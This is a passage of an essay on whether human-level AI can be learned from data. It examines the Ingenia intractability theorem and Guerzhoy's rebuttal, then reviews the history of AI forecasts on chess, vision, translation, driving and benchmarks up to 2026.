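Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, found something similar for language in 2025. They tracked language models of eight sizes through training and compared them with recordings of the brain's language areas. The resemblance grew mainly while the models were learning grammar, and was less closely related to their later gains in reasoning and knowledge of the world. Once the models were better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer came with greater resemblance. A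 developer can therefore keep improving a model without making it more like the brain's language areas. This does not show that the models reason differently from people, because other parts of the brain do much of people's reasoning.

The argument that human-level AI must be near because networks already work like brains is therefore weak. The opposite argument, that networks cannot match people because they work differently, is no stronger. Its supporters would need to identify an ability that only the human mechanism could supply.

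Centaur can repeat 256 digits, which people cannot do, so it fails as a model of the mind. The same ability makes it better than a person at remembering a long password. Whether a machine models the mind well is therefore a different question from whether it is dangerous. A good model has to reproduce human limitations, but a machine needs only abilities to be dangerous, and may be more dangerous without the limitations.

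An unfamiliar mechanism affects how far people can trust a machine. Employers assume that someone who can pass a difficult exam can also follow a simple instruction, because in people the two abilities usually go together. Centaur predicted thousands of people's choices but failed to follow an instruction simple enough for a child. Success at a hard task is poor evidence that such a machine will succeed at an easy one, and it may make mistakes where no human supervisor would think to look.

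## Has it been proved that human-level behaviour cannot be learned from data?

Most claims that machines cannot learn what people do are predictions, which better training could overturn, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that each of the mind's computations may be quick to run. But they argue that finding the right program by learning from data is intractable, so anything engineers build "within the next few decades or so" will be a decoy at best. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after the imaginary engineer Dr Ingenia, who tries to create human-like AI by machine learning.

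### Dr Ingenia's task

Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations that people might be in with things they might do. A string of *n* zeros and ones describes each situation *s*. There is a fixed set *B* of possible behaviours, and a smaller set *B*ₛ contains those that are human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than *K* bits for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

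Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the score Ingenia would get by guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat that score.

Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in each situation. Guessing then scores 0.02. If *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, the margin over guessing can be as small as 1/*n*, or one divided by any fixed power of *n*. With 1,000 bits and a margin of 1/*n*, the program needs a score of 0.021, which means acting like a person in 21 situations out of 1,000 instead of 20. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program once in a thousand attempts.

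Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant information. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be harder still. ScienceBlog quotes Guest's summary that "there is no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise".

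### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a quick method for solving AI-by-Learning would also give a quick method for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem another researcher had already shown to be hard.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces pairs, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and an answer that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one of two things is true, and the problem is to say which:

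- Perfect: some efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right answer.
- Chance: no program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = ½, the extra term in the second case is less than a billionth, so the two cases are almost as different as they could be. But nobody can tell them apart by trying every program to see whether one is perfect, because there are more than 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

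The reduction goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a quick method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source. Treat each string as a "situation" and its answer as the only "human-like" behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing scores 0.5.
3. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the source, and test the resulting program on fresh ones. Do this many times and keep the program with the best score.
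4. In the perfect case, each run has a small but real chance of finding a program that beats guessing by the required margin. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability that 5,000 runs all fail is less than 1%.
5. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length beats guessing by more than a negligible amount, however often the method runs.
6. So a clear lead over guessing indicates the perfect case, and the lack of one indicates the chance case. Every step is quick, so this solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

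Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's quick method cannot exist, because it would contradict a theorem Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

Hirahara showed that learning short programs is NP-hard, using a reduction that involves random choices. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a selection of weights that adds up to a given total. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give quick methods for everything in NP. Concluding that learning short programs is intractable also requires the unproven assumption that NP contains problems no quick algorithm can solve, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe both, so the assumption is not the weak point of the argument.

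Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources, including samples. In the perfect case, though, the number of samples is manageable. A standard result in the theory of learning, which Aaronson (2011) connects with the philosophical problem of induction, gives the number of examples that is enough:

examples = ln(*N*/*p*) ÷ *e*

Here *N* is the number of candidate programs, *e* is the error rate the learner accepts, and *p* is the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample. For all programs of up to 1,000 bits, with *e* and *p* both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. A program of that length that fits them all will almost certainly do well on new ones. The difficulty in Ingenia is finding such a program among 10³⁰¹ candidates. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that a fast learner could extrapolate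 from any data that a fast program generates, if it could also estimate the length of the shortest fast program that generates a given set of data.

### Any data or human data

Guerzhoy circulated a rebuttal in 2024 and published it in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. He agrees the proof shows that a computer can quickly generate some kinds of data from which no such system can learn. But van Rooij and colleagues wanted to show that human behaviour is data of this kind, and the proof contains nothing about human behaviour.

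The gap is in the second step. The reduction takes an arbitrary source of strings and answers, labels the answers "human-like", and requires Ingenia's method to work on them. That would be justified if the method had to work for every possible source, but a method that only has to work for data from people could fail on all the other sources and still do everything that Ingenia wants.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by applying the same steps to other tasks. One is classifying the photographs in ImageNet, which has more than a million of them in 1,000 categories. Relabelling the reduction's arbitrary answers as "correct ImageNet categories" instead of "human-like behaviours" would seem to prove that no machine can learn to classify these photographs better than chance. The best networks get about 90% of them right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The same steps would also seem to prove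 that a machine cannot learn to sort pictures into bright and dark ones, a task that takes a few lines of code and very little data.

A cipher is an example of a source that seems unlearnable. Suppose each example pairs a random string with the first bit of its encrypted form, and the encryption uses a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can write a short program that always predicts the bit correctly. Without the key, no known practical method predicts it better than guessing, and trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

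Even here, NP-hardness alone would not be enough to rule out learning. Ciphers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, found that if one-way functions did not exist, strong learning algorithms would be possible even if typical problems in NP were hard. Most cryptographers think that one-way functions do exist, so there are probably some sources of data that no efficient algorithm can learn. Anyone using this to argue against human-level AI has to show that human behaviour is hard to learn in the way that a cipher is.

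### The worst case and the actual case

A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people care about. One example is choosing weights that add up to a given total. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each is heavier than all the lighter ones together. Then one can work down from the heaviest, taking each weight that still fits. To make 11, one takes 8, skips 4, then takes 2 and 1. With 100 such weights, this method needs 100 steps.

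Proteins are a more realistic example. They are chains of molecules that fold into particular shapes, and finding the best shape for an arbitrary chain is intractable in the standard mathematical models. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a LessWrong post, attributes this success to evolution, which produced a structured set of proteins that biologists had sampled well. On this view nobody has solved the general problem, and a program specialised for evolved proteins will fail on arbitrary chains. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that AI has overcome intractability, but it gives little reason to worry less about human-level AI. Human behaviour is also a product of evolution, and a machine would only need to handle that special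 case.

Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier than the real one in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution. Their result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

The low target also makes their conclusion about existing systems hard to believe. They write that today's AI fails to meet even the standard in the theorem. Suppose that in 1% of situations the human response is fairly obvious, such as returning a greeting. A program that gets half of these right and guesses everywhere else scores

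0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0248

This is above the 0.021 that Ingenia needed. A defender could answer that easy situations become vanishingly rare as descriptions of situations get longer. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about human life and would need evidence from outside the proof.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but such a program can still perform excellently. About 10³⁰¹ different situations can be described in 1,000 bits. A program that gets one in a million of them wrong is wrong in about 10²⁹⁵ situations and still right 99.9999% of the time.

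The theorem also doesn't yield a date, because a result about how the required computation grows doesn't establish how much a particular system would need for training, or whether that will be possible within "a few decades". *10 quick takes about AGI*, another LessWrong post, concludes from this that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That goes too far, since banks rely every day on the practical difficulty of breaking ciphers. However, the evidence for that difficulty is years of failed attacks on particular ciphers with keys of a particular length, and nobody has comparable evidence about learning human behaviour.

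### Inductive bias

No learning method can work equally well on every source, because data alone never determine what to predict next. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign 0 or 1 to each string. A learner who has seen the answers for six strings can eliminate all but four rules. For each of the two remaining strings, two of those rules give 0 and two give 1. If the learner has no preference among rules, the six answers therefore don't help it predict the seventh.

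Real learners do have preferences, which computer scientists call their inductive bias. If the six answers all match the first bit of the string, most people would expect the other two to match it, because they favour simple rules. Many image-recognition networks apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so what they learn about a cat in the left corner also applies to a cat in the right corner. This bias is good for photographs but would be useless for a table of numbers with unrelated columns.

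Bias can determine whether a problem is hopeless or trivial. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 bits, and the answer is 1 whenever an odd number of those positions contain a 1. *The subset parity learning problem* describes this as a game in which one player picks the secret positions and the other picks a network and a way of training it by gradient descent. With many positions, the second player has almost no chance. A guess that is wrong about just one of the 100 positions still gives the right answer only half the time, so training can't detect that the guess is close.

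A different method solves the same problem almost immediately. It assumes that the rule has this form, treats each example as an equation, and solves the equations with an extended version of school algebra. If the answers contain no errors, slightly more than 100 examples are normally enough. Both methods use the same source and differ only in their biases.

Guerzhoy thinks inductive bias is a fundamental barrier to repairing the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues could ignore it because they allowed arbitrary sources of data, and for any bias there is some source it does not suit. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that the bias of a particular kind of system does not suit human data.

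The claim that no method could work is too strong when the data come from a single source. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program would run quickly and meet Ingenia's target. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, so repairing the theorem would require a proof that people cannot find a quick method for human data, not that none exists. Complexity theory has no standard way to prove that.

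### What a repaired proof would need

The other barrier Guerzhoy identifies is the definition of "human-like". In the theorem, *B*ₛ is a set of behaviours, and nothing determines which ones belong to it. To prove a result about people, a mathematician would need a description of human behaviour precise enough to show that learning it is hard. Cognitive science has no such description, and producing one would involve much of the work of developing a theory of the mind.

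"Human-like" and "human-level" also differ, although van Rooij and colleagues draw the same conclusion about both. If someone is asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, human-like responses include a wrong answer, a laugh and a request for paper. A machine that immediately gives the right answer outperforms most people, but its answer might fall outside *B*ₛ and so fail Ingenia's test. Even a sound proof that machines cannot imitate people would therefore leave open whether they can match what people achieve.

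Guerzhoy doubts that one could avoid defining all of human behaviour by finding a part of it that is provably hard to learn, because someone would still have to define that part. The part would also have to matter. Choosing passwords is part of human behaviour, for example, and no machine could learn a stranger's well-chosen password from other people's behaviour. But no person could either, so a machine wouldn't need to do this to reach human-level ability.

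Van Rooij and colleagues also argue against building human-level AI in pieces. They point out that if there were quick ways to learn each ability and to combine the abilities, there would be a quick way to learn the whole. The inference is valid, but it rules out the piecemeal approach only if learning the whole is intractable, and they have not shown that for human data.

In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal of language and literature, van Rooij presented a narrower version of the result, that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is much easier to defend, because nobody can guarantee success with a method that assumes nothing about what it is learning. But developers make assumptions whenever they choose a network and a training method, and the question is whether those assumptions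 are good enough. Van Rooij and Guest relied on the theorem again in their June 2026 article on psychology and AI, and do not seem to have answered Guerzhoy directly.

The rebuttal does not refute their objection to calling human-level AI inevitable. They say that anyone who makes that claim must have a tractable procedure that is bound to find human-level AI, and nobody has shown that training is such a procedure. But a forecaster who only thinks human-level AI is likely does not need a guarantee. Engineers trained networks to recognise photographs without first having proof that it would work.

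Guerzhoy refutes a supposed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data, but he does not prove that it can. Human behaviour may still contain patterns that no practical method will find. He thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone has formally proved it possible.

### Evolution and childhood

By Guerzhoy's separate argument from evolution, the sceptic must either give up P ≠ NP or accept that creatures that talk arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident is logically possible. But an event as unlikely as 1,000 coin tosses all landing heads has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If there are 10²⁴ planets in the observable universe, the chance of it happening on any of them is still only about 10⁻²⁷⁷. The sceptic would therefore have to suppose that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. The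 accident might then happen on some planet, and by the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom discussed, we would have to be on it.

A sceptic who believes that P ≠ NP could more easily reply, as Guerzhoy's rebuttal suggests, that producing language users might be intractable in general but feasible in the particular case of the Earth. The sceptic would then have to give up the argument from intractability, because the case that engineers face might be feasible too.

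Children are better evidence than evolution that human abilities are learnable. Evolution could have succeeded once by luck, but nearly every child learns to talk from limited experience. So learning human language from data is tractable for a learner that starts with a child's brain. A sceptic can reply that the hard part was evolving the right inductive bias, and that engineers may never find one as good.

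Present language models seem to have a worse inductive bias than people. By the age of about 13, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The models learned fluent language anyway, because the internet could supply the extra text. It cannot supply 100,000 times as much experience of nursing or running a school as a person has. To learn skills like these, models would need a better inductive bias, a way to transfer what they learned from text, or somewhere to practise, as chess programs do by playing millions of games against themselves.

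## How well have people judged which tasks are hard for machines?

Since nobody has proved that machines can or cannot learn what people do, forecasters have to judge which tasks will be hard. Researchers and their critics have made these judgments publicly since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. They have both overestimated and underestimated how hard tasks would be, sometimes for the same task.

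### Ten years from 1957

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon had announced them on 14 November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules.

| Forecast | Position in 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | The best programs played like weak club players | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
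| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated people since the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | A computer had composed a string quartet, which few critics admired | In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's piece for one by Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Some did | Some still do, but most never have |

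Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. In 1956 their program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes a passage in which they expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as people do within a "visible future". They knew that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a fixed set of options. They expected heuristics, or rules of thumb, to let computers handle the rest.

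The strongest chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions. In a reminiscence on the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one person who had read about Simon and Newell's chess program recalls laughing at the forecast because "I knew too much about chess."

### Seeing and translating

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) was a plan for summer workers at an MIT laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert chose vision partly because people could work on its sub-problems separately. The programs would first divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They would then describe each region and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

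Papert expected the workers to make real progress towards naming objects in one summer, though people often exaggerate this into a plan to solve vision. The work took far longer. Three years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the laboratory's vision research in detail. The Vision Project also had its own chapter in their next request for money, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970). Computers became good at naming things in ordinary photographs only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in the main international contest from about 26% to 15%.

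Early work on machine translation inspired similar hopes. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, yet raised expectations of high-quality translation in the near future. A typical rule selected one of two English equivalents for a Russian word based on the word next to it. In a press report that Hutchins (1994) reprints, an IBM manager expected to have a machine designed for translation within three to five years. The Georgetown researchers thought they could finish the linguistic side in the same time.

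In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, published a critical report on machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended most American funding for some twenty years and left the public with the message that machine translation was hopeless. That judgement was also wrong. In the late 1980s IBM researchers began to train translation programs on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. Google offered free translation of web pages from 2006, and hundreds of millions of people came to use it.

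The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the pessimists their best argument in 1960. He pointed out that in the sentence "The box was in the pen", "pen" must mean a child's playpen, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A translator has to know the usual sizes of things, so a machine would need an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary. Bar-Hillel dismissed the idea of giving it one as hardly worth discussing. He was right that translation needs such knowledge and that more grammar rules would not supply it. He did not foresee that a neural network could learn much of it from a large share of what people have put online.

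### Driverless cars

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to computerize. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver responds to so many things at once. In March 2004, 15 robot vehicles set out on a desert course of about 140 miles in a race run by the Pentagon's research agency, and the best one got about seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads.

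The optimists were then wrong too. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025 it was selling 250,000 rides a week, but only in a few American cities.

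A car can impress passengers long before anyone knows whether it is safe. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the probability of it covering *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*)

This falls to 5% when *m* is about 275 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Engineers can shorten the job by counting minor crashes and using simulations, but a few thousand smooth miles provide very little evidence about deaths, so forecasters who relied on an enjoyable test ride were judging only the easy part of the problem.

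### Moravec's paradox

Researchers were surprised that machines could do logic long before they could see. The success of Logic Theorist and its successor had seemed to support an old belief that reasoning is the highest form of human intelligence, which Allen Newell traces back to Aristotle in *This Could Be Important*. On that view, once machines could reason, it should have been easy to make them do what any toddler or dog can do.

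The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite view in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built a huge amount of efficient machinery for both, which works without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. We find it hard because we are bad at it, so a machine does not have to be very good to match us.

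In 1998 he put numbers on this. The retina at the back of the eye detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as big as the retina, so Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need some 100 trillion instructions a second to match it. By contrast, a person multiplying two large numbers on paper performs only a few steps a second. On this account, computers mastered arithmetic early because people use so little of their brain's power effectively when doing it.

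Evolutionary age is a poor predictor of the order in which machines later gained abilities, and the supply of data is a better one. Recognising objects by sight is far older than language, but networks matched people at a standard test of naming objects in photographs in about 2015, years before any program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. People have posted billions of labelled pictures and trillions of words, but almost no records of the forces on their fingertips as they fold a shirt.

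The paradox may also come partly from which tasks people discuss. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, surprise no one, so a list of surprises leaves them out and makes human and machine abilities look more opposed than they are.

Robots have improved unevenly, as the data explanation would suggest. Engineers can easily simulate a walking robot and let it fall over millions of times, so legged machines now cross rough ground well. Cloth, cables and slippery food are much harder to simulate, and robot hands have improved less than legs. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

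This is real factory work that few robots guided by general-purpose models could have done a few years earlier. But at one part every ten seconds, a 4% failure rate means about 115 failures in an eight-hour shift. The robot also works in one place with known parts, whereas a cleaner faces a different mess in every house. Moravec's paradox still holds for skilled manual work in unfamiliar places, but it is weakening for walking and no longer applies to recognising objects.

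### Chess and Go

In a 1965 paper for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that skilled people follow rules, mocked Simon and Newell's chess forecast and reported that their program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Many researchers took him to mean that no computer would ever play decent chess. In 1967 they arranged a game between him and Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT. Mac Hack won, which refuted the claim they had attributed to him. Dreyfus complained that he had only described what existing programs could do, which is a fair reading of what he wrote about chess.

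In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence. If challenged to a game, it might say that it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue won at chess mostly by searching through possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35⁸ positions, or more than two trillion. A method called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Once the computer has found a safe move, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that wins the computer's queen, without looking at the other replies. In the best case, this cuts two trillion positions to about three million. Deep Blue examined some 200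 million positions a second and scored each one on features such as which pieces were left and how safe the king was.

After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought and now realised that it did not. His revised view was correct, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, though a critic could call the revision moving the goalposts. Dreyfus had been right that people do not play by examining millions of positions, but a machine did not have to play as people do. In 2023, Hofstadter said that the progress of language models had shaken some of his most basic beliefs about the mind.

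Go seemed too hard for this kind of search. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and nobody can judge a position by counting pieces. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played the game, said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016.

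AlphaGo still searched, but two trained networks guided its search. One, trained on millions of positions from human games, picked out moves a strong player might consider. The other, trained on the program's games against itself, estimated who was winning. Together they supplied something like the judgement that Go players had thought machines lacked. Like Deep Blue, though, AlphaGo could play only one game.

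### The trophy and the suitcase

After chess, some researchers wanted a test that a narrow program could not pass. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed one that used pairs of sentences, and named it after Terry Winograd, who had written the first pair. In a well-known example, the program must work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". The grammar stays the same, so a program seems to need the kind of knowledge about sizes that Bar-Hillel described to get both right.

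In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right, when guessing would have got about 45%. By 2019 a language model had reached 90% on the standard set of these problems. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the test, later announced with colleagues that it had been defeated, though they did not believe that machines had acquired common sense.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had found one reason to doubt the scores. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose the lions as the meaning of "they" just because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. The researchers collected new problems and filtered out those with such clues. The model that got 90% on the old set got 79% on the new one, where people got 94%. It had learned more than word associations, but less than its original score suggested. Later models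 closed most of the gap with people, and GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023.

### Mathematics

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of very hard problems for school pupils. The typical superforecaster said 2035 and the typical specialist said 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored high enough for a gold medal by solving five of the six problems.

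The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. One surprise would prove little, but the institute found the same pattern in three other AI tests. Across all four, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The tests are related, so the four errors aren't independent, but both groups clearly expected slower progress.

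The medal is also harder to dismiss than Deep Blue's victory, because DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, which could also summarise a contract or debug a program. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the time limit for pupils.

Models improved even faster on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems from Epoch AI. In November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones he had seen to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch then added Tier 4, an even harder group of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

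Those two scores come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for those, a score of 5% would be about 9% of the sound problems. The rise to 97.6% would still be nearly as remarkable.

FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check. Solving them is a different skill from choosing a question worth asking, or from finding a proof when nobody knows whether one exists. Some evidence about finding such proofs comes from *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which OpenAI states that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since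 the 1970s. OpenAI mentioned this because it was puzzled that the same model did so badly at simple puzzle games.

### Games without instructions

The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how machines deal with the unfamiliar. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

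A harness is the software that passes a model's moves to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% and cost less to run with another harness, which saved its hidden reasoning and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum effort.

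A lack of memory therefore explains some of what looked like a lack of intelligence. A person who had to work from brief notes after every move would also play badly. In July OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing the same two settings, so the March models would probably also have done better with those changes. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress.

By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize had listed a score of 100% for GPT-6.2. Its table does not give the harness for each score, so some of the increase from 62.7% may come from the harness rather than the model. The table also lets readers compare three generations of the test, each of which ARC Prize designed to be harder for machines than the one before.

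| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

François Chollet designed the first test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new skills. Inkling 2 Small is two points behind GPT-6.2 on that test but 97 points behind on the third. Differences in harness might explain part of this, but a high score on the first test evidently does not guarantee the ability to explore and plan in a new game.

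Chollet has also claimed that language models are a dead end on the way to general intelligence, and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Systems built on language models have since passed all three of his organisation's tests. Chollet could fairly reply that developers also train these systems to reason at length by trial and error, so they are no longer the plain text predictors he was criticising. But if language models can get this far with such additions, calling them a dead end does not help much in forecasting AI progress.

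GPT-6.2 Astra passed ARC-AGI-3 but was not better than its predecessor at everything. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that the model interrupts long jobs with strange questions, repeats steps in loops and gives answers that are hard to follow. The model scored 53 on an index of programming tasks, the same as its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Users who complain may not be representative, but the unchanged programming score also suggests that the model did not improve across the board.

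Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, changed its main index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Those models may have been too well adapted to the public questions, or the new tasks may have been harder for cheaper models. Either way, the old scores were a poor guide to the models' performance on the new tasks.

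### Did expertise help?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known attempt to check AI forecasts, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala first considered whether experts tend to be good at this kind of prediction. Psychologists have found that experts are most reliable when similar problems keep recurring and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have to wait that long for a single result.

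The predictions varied widely, often by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. So were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing.

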